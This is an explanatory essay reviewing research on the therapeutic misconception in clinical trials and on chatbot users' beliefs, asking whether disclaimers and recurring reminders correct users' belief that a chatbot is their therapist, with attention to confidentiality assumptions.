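# Do disclaimers and recurring reminders correct users' belief that a chatbot is their therapist?

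## What the therapeutic misconception is and how it applies to chatbots

In research ethics, the therapeutic misconception is a clinical trial participant's mistaken belief that the trial is ordinary medical care. Some ethicists now apply the term to people who confide in a chatbot and come to treat it as a therapist. Companies have responded with disclaimers, and lawmakers have started to require notices that the user is talking to a machine, in some cases repeated during a long conversation. Whether a notice corrects a user's mistaken belief depends on what that belief is, and several quite different beliefs look the same to an observer.

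Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. One was a college student with a part-time job who wanted a counselor but could not afford one, so she talked to ChatGPT instead. She knew that she was typing to an AI, and even mentioned that it might one day become "super smart" and do something bad. A notice that ChatGPT is not human would therefore have given her no new information. But her human therapists had always had her sign papers that promised to keep her disclosures private, and she assumed that ChatGPT came with the same promise: "I assume that's on what I click to agree and submit." One interview cannot show how many users think this way, but it does show that someone can know a chatbot is not human and still wrongly believe that it comes with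 a therapist's duty of confidentiality.

### The misconception in clinical trials

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and colleagues introduced the term "therapeutic misconception" in 1982, after interviewing psychiatric patients who had joined clinical trials. The trials assigned treatments at random, used placebos and untreated comparison groups, and kept both patients and doctors from knowing which treatment each patient was getting. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, recount that many of the patients did not understand what this design meant for them, and often thought somebody had picked their medication because it was the best one for them personally.

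In *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) listed three forms of the mistake and tested an educational remedy that reduced it. A trial participant may expect individualized treatment, even though the drug is assigned at random and the protocol limits the dose. She may not realize that the trial's main purpose is to produce knowledge. Or she may have unrealistic expectations of benefiting because she misunderstands the trial's methods.

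Henderson and colleagues, unlike some others, deliberately exclude inflated hopes from the misconception. Under their definition, a person has the misconception if she does not understand that "the defining purpose of clinical research is to produce generalizable knowledge", whether or not she might also benefit. The word "defining" is a compromise. At a workshop in 2005, the group had considered a quiz question about what a study is for. They all agreed that "only to help patients enrolled in the study" was wrong, but they could not agree whether the right answer was to help only future patients or both groups.

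They left out hope because somebody can understand a trial's purpose and still be too optimistic about the drug. The ethicists Horng and Grady had already named this error therapeutic misestimation. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* illustrates it with a professional violinist who may know that she is in a trial but badly underrates the risk that the drug will damage the nerves in her fingertips. Horng and Grady held that the misconception is always an ethical problem, while the seriousness of a misestimation depends on its size and on the patient's circumstances.

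People can also know a fact and fail to apply it to themselves. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, an account of a lecture Appelbaum gave in 2021, describes a college-educated woman of 25 in a study comparing two medications and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She described the three groups without prompting and knew that assignment would be random. When the interviewer asked how her medication would be selected, she said she had no idea and added, "I hope it isn't by chance." She then defined "random" correctly, wondered aloud whether the study worked that way, and concluded that it did not.

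Bioethicists would say that she understood randomization without appreciating it. In *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, Largent, Morain and Karlawish (2026) explain that a person who understands randomization might compare it to flipping a coin, while a person who appreciates it might say that she herself could get either the drug or the placebo. A quiz on how randomization works would not have caught the woman's mistake.

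### Carrying the idea over to chatbots

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, applied the term "therapeutic misconception" to mental-health chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa, which lead users through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured form of talking therapy. In their version, the user underestimates the chatbot's limits and overestimates its ability to give therapeutic support.

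Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon illustrate the therapeutic misconception with a hypothetical patient, Jane, who has depression and anxiety, has lost her job, and travels about two hours to each weekly session. Her therapist suggests a $10-a-month chatbot that will track her mood, offer therapy exercises when she seems distressed, and alert the therapist if things get worse. For a month Jane does well, and she tells the chatbot things she never told her therapist. Later, under stress from a new job, she expresses suicidal thoughts to it. The chatbot offers exercises, reading and hotline numbers, and notifies the therapist, who calls her. Jane complains that the chatbot failed to give her proper care. They call this a therapeutic misconception because Jane expected from the chatbot what she used to get from her therapist.

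Jane's case suggests that disclosure may not solve the problem, because she had already received a good disclosure from her own therapist, who told her what the chatbot was for. Jane may also have been disappointed by the chatbot rather than mistaken about what kind of thing it was. The chatbot did alert the therapist, as promised.

The term "therapeutic misconception" appears to be used loosely when applied to chatbots. Overestimating what a chatbot can do closely resembles misestimation, which Henderson and colleagues excluded from their definition in a paper that Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon cite. The term now covers two errors that need different corrections. A sentence such as "this is not a therapist" at least addresses a mistake about what the chatbot is, but correcting a mistake about how much it helps takes evidence, which is hard to fit in one line on a screen.

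Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon trace the misconception to misleading marketing, the bond users form with the chatbot, biased design, and users' false sense of autonomy in managing their mental health. They found that Woebot's website said the product should "not replace clinical care" but also pointed out that traditional care is not always there when people need it, and a user could reasonably take away either message.

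They call this bond a digital therapeutic alliance. In psychotherapy, the alliance is the working relationship between patient and therapist, which the psychologist Edward Bordin described as agreement on goals, assignment of tasks, and an emotional bond. The digital alliance is "user-perceived", meaning that the user feels she and the app are working together toward her goals, though the app cannot form a genuine therapeutic relationship with her. Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 studies in *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist* and knew of no standard definition. Several of the studies measured the alliance with a questionnaire built for human therapy. A high score shows that the user feels a bond, but not that she thinks she is talking to a person. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon cite research in which users described Woebot as "a real person that showed concern",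 even though Woebot reminded them that it was not a real person.

The term is still uncommon in this field. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only two articles that mention therapeutic misconception as a harm. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *Fatal deception*, has since used it to interpret seven lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but he relied on the plaintiffs' allegations, which no court had yet ruled on.

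Chatbot users are like trial participants in that both bring expectations from earlier care to something that resembles care but also serves other purposes. Researchers run trials to produce knowledge, and companies need commercial chatbots to earn money or attract users. The comparison is weaker for individualized treatment, because a trial participant who expects a tailored dose is usually wrong, while a chatbot does tailor its replies to the user. However, no professional with a duty to act in the user's interest chooses those replies.

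The comparison with clinical trials is limited because a chatbot user may have no clinician at all. Trial participants do meet real clinicians, and the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission stated in 2001 that it is not a misconception for them to expect good clinical care during research. They misunderstand why the clinicians in trials do what they do.

She may not go through a consent process either. Largent and colleagues describe consent to research as disclosing information, helping people understand it, and supporting a voluntary decision. An ethics board reviews the materials, and a researcher can check a participant's understanding by asking questions like "Is what we're talking about research or clinical care?" Clicking "agree" on a chatbot's terms usually involves no such conversation. The student who used ChatGPT had treated that click as a substitute for a therapist's signed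 form.

### Four beliefs that a notice might correct

People who treat a chatbot as a therapist may believe that it is human (identity), that it is a qualified therapist (qualification), that a therapist's duties, such as confidentiality, apply to it (protections), or that it understands and cares about them (care). They can hold any of these beliefs without the others.

The identity belief is false whenever software writes the replies. But in hybrid services, a human coach or clinician may write some of the messages. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon want these services to tell users when a chatbot takes over.

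The belief that a chatbot is a qualified therapist is false if no licensed professional is providing the therapy. This is easy to check, but by "qualified" a user may mean competent more than credentialed. Some students in *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists* thought that generative AI could offer therapy like a human professional's because it could "generate more suitable advice". A student who reasons this way can accept that the chatbot has no license without changing anything else she believes about it.

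Whether the protections belief is false depends on the law and on who runs the service. The US health-privacy law HIPAA binds certain healthcare providers and their business associates, and Kwesi and colleagues note that most general-purpose chatbot services are neither. According to *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), lawyers can subpoena chatbot conversations, and terms of service allow companies to share them and train models on them. The belief might be true of a chatbot that a clinic provides to its patients. The belief also covers more than confidentiality. A therapist who thinks a patient is in danger may have to break confidentiality and call for help, and Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon point out that nobody has settled who has that duty when the patient has told only an app.

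The belief that a chatbot cares about the user is the hardest to check. It is false if there is no concern behind the caring words, and nobody can look that up in a license register or statute. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 people who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. Most believed that it understood them, but not that it felt or cared as a human would. One described something like half-belief, saying "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" that the empathy is real. A few expected better data protection from a chatbot designed to be empathic, so a user can doubt that a chatbot cares and still expect it to protect their data.

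We can't tell from the words "my therapist" which of these beliefs a user holds, if any. She may be speaking figuratively, as people do when they call a long run therapy. Participants in *A Conditional Companion* (2026), all of whom had mental health disorders, saw chatbots as companions and friends but acknowledged their limits for deeper therapeutic work. A user may also be right that the chatbot helps. Malouin-Lachance and colleagues cite reviews that found chatbots produced moderate to large improvements in depression and anxiety, though with a high risk of bias and little long-term follow-up. If a disclaimer persuaded a user who was benefiting that she wasn't, it could replace a true belief with a false one.

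### From notice to conduct

A disclaimer or reminder changes what a user does only if she notices it, understands it, believes it, applies it to herself, and acts on it. Most of this sequence comes from research on product warnings. Andrews (2011), in *Warnings and Disclosures*, a chapter in a US Food and Drug Administration guide, organizes that research around the psychologist William McGuire's steps, which run from exposure and attention through comprehension and agreement to memory, decision and action. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) use a similar order for workplace warnings. Applying the message to oneself comes from consent research, where it is called appreciation. It is a separate step here because the woman in the placebo study noticed, understood and believed what she was told but did not apply it to herself.

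If ChatGPT had told the student that it was an AI and not a licensed therapist, she might have scrolled past the message, or agreed with it but taken it for legal boilerplate meant for somebody in worse trouble. Even if she had applied it to herself and it had corrected every mistaken belief, she might have acted the same way, because she had no money for a counselor and told her interviewers that she was thinking about how to help herself "right now". Almost all of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed regarded AI empathy as a simulation, yet almost all reported telling a chatbot more when they perceived empathy. Correcting a belief therefore does not guarantee safer behavior, and studies that measure only behavior can miss a change in belief.

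Notices also appear at different times. An onboarding disclaimer appears before first use, at sign-up or in the terms of service. An in-chat label stays on the screen or accompanies messages. A recurring reminder repeats at set intervals. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes policies that require regular, or even constant, reminders that the chatbot is not human. Timing affects whether users see a notice, but the wording determines which belief it addresses. "You are talking to an AI" is about identity, and "not a licensed professional" is about qualification. The student could have read both and still assumed that her conversations were confidential.

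## Consent-form research: what disclosure corrected and what it did not

Researchers have to explain a clinical trial to people before they join, so trials are a good place to study how explanations affect beliefs. Since the early 1980s, psychiatrists and ethicists have interviewed participants about what they thought they had agreed to. Many had misunderstood something basic. Other researchers then tried simpler forms, videos, quizzes and longer conversations, and one group tried explaining why trials work the way they do.

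### What people believed after giving consent

Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz named the therapeutic misconception in a 1982 paper that drew on interviews with people in several psychiatric studies. One of these, a schizophrenia trial, assigned placebos at random. Horng and Grady report in *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research* (2003) that some participants understood this in the abstract but could not conceive of getting the placebo themselves, because they expected the investigator to give them the best possible care. The 25-year-old woman who could define "random" made much the same mistake when she decided that her own study didn't work that way.

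In 1987 the group published figures for 88 people who had joined psychiatric studies. According to Psychiatric News, 60% did not know that treatments were assigned at random, and 40% expected theirs to be chosen according to their clinical needs. Half thought the researchers would adjust their dose to suit them, and 44% did not realize that they might get an inactive placebo.

A clearer consent form might help a patient who hasn't understood that the trial has a placebo group. But in *False hopes and best data*, Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues (1987) also described people who showed that they understood randomization, blinding and placebos, yet still believed they would get whichever treatment was most likely to help them. It's hard to see what anyone could add to the form to correct that belief.

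Some researchers objected that psychiatric patients were bound to be confused. Between 1998 and 2000, Lidz, Appelbaum and their colleague Thomas Grisso therefore interviewed 225 people who had just agreed to join one of 44 trials at two medical centers, in Massachusetts and Pittsburgh. Most of the trials were for non-psychiatric conditions, including cancer, heart disease, arthritis and asthma. Participants had on average about two years of education beyond high school. *Method for a Study of Therapeutic Misconception* (Grisso, 2002) reports that most interviews took place on the day of consent and the rest within a week, so forgetting is unlikely to explain much of any misunderstanding.

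The interviewers began with open questions, such as how the person had heard about the project and what it involved. Some participants' answers revealed that they did not know their "treatment" was part of a research project. The interviewers then asked more directly whether the project was meant to help people in the future or the people taking part, and "How will researchers decide who gets the study drug and who doesn't?" They also asked whether the treatment could change if a change seemed likely to help, and how the participant might benefit personally.

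A scorer then read the whole transcript, looking for two beliefs. One was that the researchers would tailor the treatment to the participant in ways the study did not allow. The other was that the participant would benefit in a way that was medically impossible or that the study's design ruled out. Clear evidence of either belief was enough. Someone who knew the treatment was randomized and double-blind but also thought it would be individualized still counted as having the misconception, because the researchers assumed that people can hold conflicting beliefs. This rule is important for testing disclaimers, because a scorer who stopped at the correct statement would have passed the people Appelbaum was worried about.

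*Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument* (Dunn, Palmer and colleagues, 2006) summarizes the results published in *Therapeutic misconception in clinical research* (Appelbaum, Lidz and Grisso, 2004). Of the 225 participants, 31% had inaccurate beliefs about how individualized their treatment would be, 51% had unreasonable beliefs about benefit, and 62% had one or both. The misconception was more common among people who were older, had less education or rated their own health as worse. A related paper, *Therapeutic misconception and the appreciation of risks in clinical trials* (Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2004), reported that 23.9% of 155 participants in 40 trials could name no risk or disadvantage of taking part.

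Some of these people may have believed what somebody told them rather than ignored the truth. The interviewers knew what was on each consent form but had no record of what the research staff had said aloud, and Grisso notes that the form, the protocol and the spoken account were often inconsistent. Appelbaum thinks investigators rarely if ever deceive people on purpose, but in his 2021 lecture he pointed out that they avoid the word "experiment" and give trials names like BEST, MAGIC and MIRACL.

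Dunn and colleagues controlled what people heard. A staff member read a one-page description of a made-up drug trial to each of 87 patients aged 50 or over with schizophrenia or a related disorder, and answered their questions. Straight afterwards, with a copy of the page still in front of them, the patients marked six statements true or false. Only 27 got all six right, although the page contained all the information they needed. A clear majority knew that the researcher would not know who was getting which drug, but only just over half knew that the researcher could not pick the drug that would help them most.

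Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that patients had the most trouble with statements whose correct answer was "false", and that some people tend to agree with whatever they hear. So they asked 21 of the patients to explain their answers. Those who had answered correctly mostly understood the idea, and the explanations from those who had answered wrongly gave more definite evidence of the misconception. The true/false format probably inflated the error rate somewhat, but it didn't create the errors.

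Long interviews are slow and expensive, and in 2012 Appelbaum, Lidz and their collaborators published a questionnaire to replace them. It has ten statements, covering individualized treatment, benefit and the purpose of the study. One of them, for example, is that the study aims to give each person the best possible treatment available. They tried it on 220 people in real trials at four academic medical centers. About half (50.5%) showed the misconception on at least one of the three topics: 35% on benefit, 24.5% on individualized treatment and 15% on purpose. (The head counts behind these percentages imply a base of 200 people, not 220.)

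### Simpler forms, videos and longer conversations

Researchers have been trying to write better consent forms for decades. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, cite a review of work from 1961 to 2006 in which only 54% of patients and participants adequately understood the aim of their study, 50% understood randomization, and 44% understood that they could withdraw.

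In 2004, Flory and Emanuel reviewed attempts to improve participants' understanding of consent disclosures. They found that multimedia presentations and enhanced consent forms had had only limited success. Having a member of the study team or a neutral educator spend more time talking one on one with each participant seemed to work best. Emanuel said in a trade-press interview, *Study needed on consent process*, that ethics boards should ask anyone who wants to make a consent video to evaluate how effective it is. He estimated that "a few million bucks" would pay for rigorous studies of all the methods.

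Nishimura and colleagues updated the review with trials up to September 2010, for a total of 54 interventions. They could pool the results for 22 of these. The pooled effect is the difference between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations so that quizzes with different scoring can be combined.

| Approach | Interventions | Share with a significant improvement in understanding | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) |
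|---|---|---|---|
| Video or computer presentation | 16 | 31% | 0.30 (−0.23 to 0.84) |
| Enhanced consent form | 22 | 41% | 1.73 (0.99 to 2.47) |
| Extended discussion | 6 | 50% | 0.53 (0.21 to 0.84) |
| Quiz with feedback | 3 | 33% | not pooled |
| Other | 7 | 29% | not pooled |

By these numbers, the enhanced forms did much better, which is surprising given what Flory and Emanuel had concluded. An effect of 1.73 would put the average reader of an enhanced form ahead of roughly 96% of the people who read the old one. Most of the individual trials don't show an effect that large. In one, researchers rewrote a college-level form at a seventh-grade level, shortened it and added graphics, and scores went from 56% to 58%.

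Nine of the 22 enhanced forms improved understanding significantly, but eight of those nine were tested on readers considering a simulated study. The ninth was used in a real study of recent mothers, where the researchers had changed the procedure so that people had to opt out instead of opting in, which has little to do with clearer writing. In four other trials, researchers gave a simplified form to people deciding about a real study. Scores rose by between one and three percentage points, and none of the increases was significant. A simpler form probably helps people who read it as an exercise, but there is much less reason to think that it helps a patient making a decision about her own illness.

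Conversation has a smaller pooled effect but a better record with real patients. In one trial, an oncology nurse telephoned cancer patients after the usual explanation, and their scores were 83%, against 66% for patients who got no call. In another, doctors raised cancer patients' understanding from 62% to 74% by following a uniform procedure of telling them everything. But a second conversation with the enrolling physician did little for patients with HIV (63% against 60%), and in Vellore, India, parents of malnourished children scored 73% whether a nurse counseled them individually or led a group discussion. With only six trials, it's hard to say why some conversations help and others don't.

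Videos and computer presentations have usually done little to improve understanding. In one of the better results, a touch-screen presentation about cancer research raised patients' scores to only 34%, compared with 17% for a brochure. Christopher and colleagues cite a later Cochrane review in which audio-visual consent materials had an extremely small effect on understanding. *A randomized study of multimedia informational aids for research* (2017) reports somewhat better results. People learned more from simple aids that combined a voice-over with pictures than from text alone, but adding a story with characters made no difference, and scores remained fairly low.

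Appelbaum's own group had tried changing who explained the research. Benson, Roth and colleagues (1988), in *Information disclosure, subject understanding, and informed consent in psychiatric research*, observed 88 consent sessions in four psychiatric studies and compared the investigators' standard disclosure with three experimental methods. In one, an independent educator explained the research to the patient. The educators gave the most complete information, and patients who got better information understood more. But diagnosis and severity of illness predicted understanding better than anything else, and the most severely ill patients could gain much less from a better explanation. If the same is true of chatbot notices, they will help the most unwell users least.

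Adding an independent person doesn't always help either. In a later trial with a simulated study, scores were 81% when a neutral facilitator sat in on the participant's meeting with the investigator and 82% otherwise.

A more basic problem with most of this research is that a person can pass a test on the consent information and still have the misconception. Nishimura and colleagues included only objective tests of whether participants understood that information. In one trial, elderly volunteers who got a question wrong took the quiz again, up to three times, and averaged 89%, against 69% for volunteers who took it once. They may have understood the study better by the end, but they had also had more practice at the quiz. To find out whether an explanation changes what people expect for themselves, researchers have to ask them directly.

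### Explaining the reasons for the design

In *Why Is Therapeutic Misconception So Prevalent?* (2015), Lidz, Appelbaum and four colleagues argue that accurate information often fails to correct the misconception mainly because researchers and participants think about a trial differently, rather than because of poor disclosure or incompetent patients. In their view, researchers think of a trial as a way to find out whether a treatment works, while most participants think about it in terms of their own medical problem and interpret each new fact accordingly. For example, a patient may see a blood test that serves only the study as closer monitoring of her condition.

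If this is right, more facts won't help much, because the patient will fit them into the same frame. She needs to know what the trial is for before she hears how it works. In 2002, Lidz and Appelbaum proposed in *The therapeutic misconception* that researchers explain how research differs from treatment. Christopher and colleagues, including Lidz and Appelbaum, developed this idea into a method they call scientific reframing and tested it in a randomized trial.

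The researchers recruited patients in Massachusetts who were being treated for heart disease, cancer, depression, diabetes or high blood pressure. None of them was in a clinical trial or likely to be invited to join one. Each patient learned about a hypothetical trial for their own illness, modeled on real trials. Patients with diabetes, for instance, heard about a comparison of a new inhaled insulin with an approved one. The control group watched a narrated slideshow on a tablet that covered the usual consent information. The other group saw 12 minutes of additional slides before watching the same slideshow.

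The narrator of these slides first explained that the researchers were comparing two treatments because they did not know which was better. Chance assigns the treatments to keep the groups comparable, and the researchers cannot influence the result. Limits on doses and on other medications are meant to keep the comparison valid. Patients and doctors don't know who is getting which drug, because their expectations could bias the results. Finally, the narrator told the patients that all of this was done to get valid results, not to improve their care.

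The patients then filled in the ten-statement questionnaire from 2012, which is scored from 10 to 50, with higher scores meaning more misconception. Of the 158 patients who agreed to take part, 154 completed the study. The 74 who had seen the extra slides averaged 24.9, and the 80 in the control group averaged 30.9. The difference was 6 points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 10, p = 0.004).

Those figures come from the paper's results section and table. In the abstract, the reframing group's average is 26.4, which makes the difference only 4.5 points, and Psychiatric News repeats the abstract's number. The discrepancy matters because the team had decided in advance that a difference of 5 points would be meaningful, and 6 points is above that threshold while 4.5 is below it. The p-value is the same in both places, so it isn't in doubt that there was an effect, but its size is less certain.

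Christopher and colleagues describe 6 points as equivalent to changing two or three of the ten answers from wrong to right, or to weakening a larger number of wrong answers. The average answer improved from 3.1 to 2.5 on what is effectively a five-point scale, where 1 would mean no misconception. After 12 minutes devoted to this subject, the typical patient was still well short of rejecting the mistaken statements outright.

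The reframing group also had more college graduates (43%, against 31% of the control group), and people with more education had less of the misconception to begin with. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for education (p = 0.017). A more serious problem is that the control group got nothing in place of the 12-minute session. The patients who saw the slides heard that the study's procedures were not there to improve their care, and soon afterwards they answered a questionnaire that included a question about whether the study was there to give them the best possible treatment. Some may have been repeating what they had just heard. The trial had no later follow-up, so it can't show whether their view of trials had changed or they simply remembered the slides.

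Researchers had long worried that people would refuse to join trials if they understood them properly. In this study, 52.4% of the reframing group said they would take part in a hypothetical trial, against 56.3% of the control group, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.603). The average misconception score was also nearly the same among the willing (27.9) and the unwilling (27.8). These results are encouraging for recruiters, but the study was too small to rule out a drop of 15 percentage points in willingness to join. Because the trial was hypothetical, saying yes also committed participants to nothing.

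If the willing and the unwilling had the same amount of misconception, as in the second result, then the misconception was not what made people want to join. They may have had other reasons, such as altruism or a realistic hope of closer medical attention. Similarly, the student who could not afford a counselor might have kept talking to ChatGPT even without believing it was a therapist.

Christopher and colleagues write in their introduction that no earlier study had examined ways to reduce the misconception. That is a bit strong, since Appelbaum and Lidz had both worked on the 1988 study with the independent educators. Later they claim more narrowly that theirs is the first study to show that an intervention specifically designed to reduce the misconception works in patients like those real trials recruit. That seems fair, because Benson and colleagues had measured patients' general understanding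 of the research and did not have a validated scale for the misconception itself.

The obvious next step was to test reframing on people who were about to join a real trial. In 2021 Appelbaum still described this as future work, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. *The effect of animated consent material on participants' willingness to enrol*, a study protocol from 2021, comes fairly close. It plans to assess animated consent material with the same questionnaire and to question people again a week later, which would help with the missing follow-up, but its participants also consider a hypothetical surgical trial. *Challenges of conducting a randomised placebo-controlled trial of spinal surgery* (2023) concerns a real trial in which some patients would get placebo surgery. The investigators asked an ethicist to check the protocol, consent form and advertisements for anything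 that might encourage the misconception. This was a sensible precaution, but the ethicist's review didn't measure what patients believed after reading the form.

### When hope counts as a mistake

All of these rates depend on what the researchers count as an error. Horng and Grady illustrate this with three imaginary patients who have advanced colon cancer and want to join the same early-stage trial. The trial's purpose is to find the highest dose that people can tolerate, and based on earlier trials, about 5% of participants will benefit.

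Mark, a retired engineer, thinks the purpose of the trial is to find out how well the drug will shrink his tumor, and puts his chance of benefit at 30% or more. Susan, a journalist, knows the trial is meant to find a safe dose and has considered that her dose might be too low to do anything, but she also puts her chance of benefit at around 30%. Thomas, a painter, understands both the purpose and the odds, and hopes to be one of the 5% who benefit. Horng and Grady say Mark has a therapeutic misconception, Susan has made a therapeutic misestimation, and Thomas is merely optimistic, which they consider harmless.

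They are less strict about Mark than later writers suggest. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* attributes to them the view that the misconception is always an ethical problem, but their own phrase is "rarely tolerable". They would accept it in some cases, if efforts to correct it had failed and the trial either closely resembled ordinary care or offered a good chance of benefit. They think Susan's error might not matter much, unlike that of a cellist who put his risk of losing his hearing at 10% when it was really 90%.

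Depending on the definition, credible figures can make the misconception look very common or fairly unusual. Appelbaum, Lidz and Grisso counted unreasonable beliefs about benefit as part of the misconception, so Susan might well have been one of their 62%. By their own figures, about half of that group were included only because of their beliefs about benefit. Without them, the rate falls to 31%. Henderson and colleagues' definition, which covers only the purpose of research, would probably give a lower rate still. On the 2012 questionnaire, just 15% went wrong on the statements about purpose.

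The correct answer isn't always obvious either. Horng and Grady's 5% was reasonable for its time, but *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* cites reviews of early-stage cancer trials in which the share of patients whose tumors responded rose from 4.2% in 1974–1982 to 12.2% in 2000–2019. A tumor that shrinks on a scan doesn't necessarily mean a longer or better life. Experts also disagree about the purpose of research. Henderson and colleagues mention a survey in which 20% of oncologists thought its main purpose was to ensure state-of-the-art therapy for the participants, so it seems harsh to mark a patient wrong for giving that answer.

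Interviewers may also misread what people mean by their answers. The bioethicist Scott Kim argues in Relias Media's *Therapeutic misconception not well understood* that most seriously ill people who join a trial do hope to benefit, and that this doesn't show that they have misunderstood the trial. He points out that much of what people mean depends on context. For example, everyone understands "Can you pass the salt?" as a request. By the same reasoning, a cancer patient who tells an interviewer that the drug will help her may be expressing determination rather than predicting an outcome. Similarly, Grisso's scorers had "a lot of trouble" with participants who said that everyone in the study got the same treatment, because some of them meant that everyone got the best treatment.

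One way around the problem is to look at everything a person says rather than at single answers. *An Approach to Evaluating the Therapeutic Misconception* describes a small pilot study of people with Parkinson's disease who had joined an early gene transfer trial. The researchers asked them how they had decided to take part, then tried to interpret their statements together. This takes longer than a questionnaire, but it makes researchers less likely to mistake a hopeful remark for a false belief.

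Some ethicists would abandon the concept of the therapeutic misconception. Wendler (2012), in *Time to stop worrying about the therapeutic misconception*, argues that what people need to understand depends on their circumstances and on the particular study, so researchers should stop trying to define, measure and dispel the misconception and should work out what each study's participants need to know. *Why we should continue to worry about the therapeutic misconception* (2013) replies that the other parts of a consent process only make sense to someone who knows what research is mainly for. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* makes a more political objection on behalf of patients' autonomy, and regards correcting their view of a trial as "paternalism dressed as ethics". It argues that research and last-resort therapy are hard to tell apart for a dying patient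 with no other options.

Wendler's point also applies to chatbots, because the student who assumed that ChatGPT would keep her disclosures confidential needed to know one specific fact. But the reply to Wendler fits her case too. If she had understood what kind of service she was using and what the company wanted from it, she might have thought to ask about confidentiality herself. The 2017 trial gives this reply some support, because the slides that reduced the misconception were mostly about reasons. It doesn't show that the reasons caused the reduction, since nobody compared the slides with 12 minutes of plain facts.

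Estimates of how common the misconception is depend on the definition used, but under any of the definitions, some people can describe randomization and still expect a treatment chosen for them personally. Standard disclosure often leaves the misconception in place. Explaining why a trial is designed as it is partly reduces it, at least right after the explanation and among people who are not actually about to join. A purpose disclosure, which tells chatbot users what the system is set up to do and for whom, is closer to that kind of explanation than simply stating that the chatbot is not a therapist.

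## Interviews and surveys: what users believe about the chatbots they confide in

If people who confide in chatbots already know that no therapist is involved, a notice telling them so won't change much, however well it's worded. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed quite a few of these people and gone through thousands of their posts on Reddit and TikTok. Hardly any of this research set out to measure the therapeutic misconception, so most of the evidence about users' beliefs comes from answers to other questions.

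### How many people do this, and what they want from it

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health support depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what they count. In *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, a survey of US adults balanced by age, sex and race, 24% reported this use. But the sample probably included too many early adopters of technology. After adjusting conservatively for this, the researchers estimated that 13 to 17 million US adults, or about 5% to 6%, might use chatbots this way.

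Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, screened 4,387 adults in April 2024 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 10% said they used AI for emotional support and mental health needs. The researchers excluded anyone who had tried this only once or twice with ChatGPT, and 64 people who failed a validity check, mostly because they had misunderstood what counted as support. This left 270 regular users (6.2% of those screened) from 29 countries, with more than a third in South Africa and only nine in the United States.

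Some surveys of narrower groups report higher rates of use. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, 2026) found that 73 of 181 applied psychology students in Belgium (40%) had some experience of using chatbots for this purpose. It also cites two US surveys. In one, from early 2024, 5% of 428 students had sought mental health support from a chatbot. In the other, 49% of 499 adults with a past or present mental health condition had done so.

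Bernaerts then surveyed those 73 students and 276 members of the Belgian public who already used chatbots this way. The public sample had seen the invitation on LinkedIn, at the end of newspaper and magazine articles, or at talks. Most people in both groups used ChatGPT, and they mainly talked to it about personal concerns (82% of the public and 77% of the students). Only about one in eight used a chatbot for companionship or to feel less lonely. The most common reason for using a chatbot was its constant availability, but 52% of the public also said they felt well supported, and 38% found a chatbot easier to talk to than a person.

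About four in five people in the public sample were or had been in psychological treatment, so most knew from experience what a therapist does. Of those currently in treatment, 64% had not told their therapist about the chatbot. When people could give reasons in their own words, four said the chatbot was better than professional support, and another four said they used it in addition to professional help. Bernaerts reports how people used chatbots and how helpful they found them, but not whether they thought of the chatbots as therapists or believed their conversations were confidential.

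The 270 people in Luo and colleagues' survey wanted many things from ChatGPT, including help with panic attacks, advice after a breakup, a diagnosis, and somewhere to vent. Only one rated it not helpful at all, but this is weaker evidence of its helpfulness because people who tried it once or twice and gave up were not eligible.

### Confidentiality

The clearest mistake users make in these studies is about confidentiality. Seven of the 21 people whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2024 thought that health regulations such as HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, covered their conversations. HIPAA generally does not cover general-purpose chatbots.

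Their reasons varied. One man supposed that because the chatbot had "a database of research", it should also have the same procedures and laws. The student who could not afford a counselor relied on the terms she had clicked. She also told the interviewers she was looking for "things that didn't feel like therapy", so a notice that ChatGPT was not therapy would have described what she wanted. Another man expected chatbots and counselors to follow the same privacy laws because the information was equally sensitive, though he may have meant what the law should be rather than what he thought it was.

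Thirteen of the 21 never read privacy policies, and only five had tried to. One woman complained that the documents were "like 18 pages" and that companies did this on purpose. Kwesi and colleagues also cite surveys by Joseph Turow in which 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other companies. In a study by Kirsten Martin, people thought privacy notices protected them more than they did. Adding another long document may therefore reassure people who should be worried.

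Seven out of 21 is a third, but even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 55%. The participants all came from Prolific, so they weren't a random sample and were probably more comfortable with technology than most people.

Some of the seven may also have been guessing. The researchers kept the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials and raised the subject only partway through the interview. This sensibly avoided attracting people who worry about privacy, but someone who has never thought about the legal status of her chats may make an assumption on the spot when an interviewer asks. One young woman who used ChatGPT instead said she hoped there were laws to protect her information but didn't know of any. A notice could still have told her something useful, although she had no false belief for it to correct.

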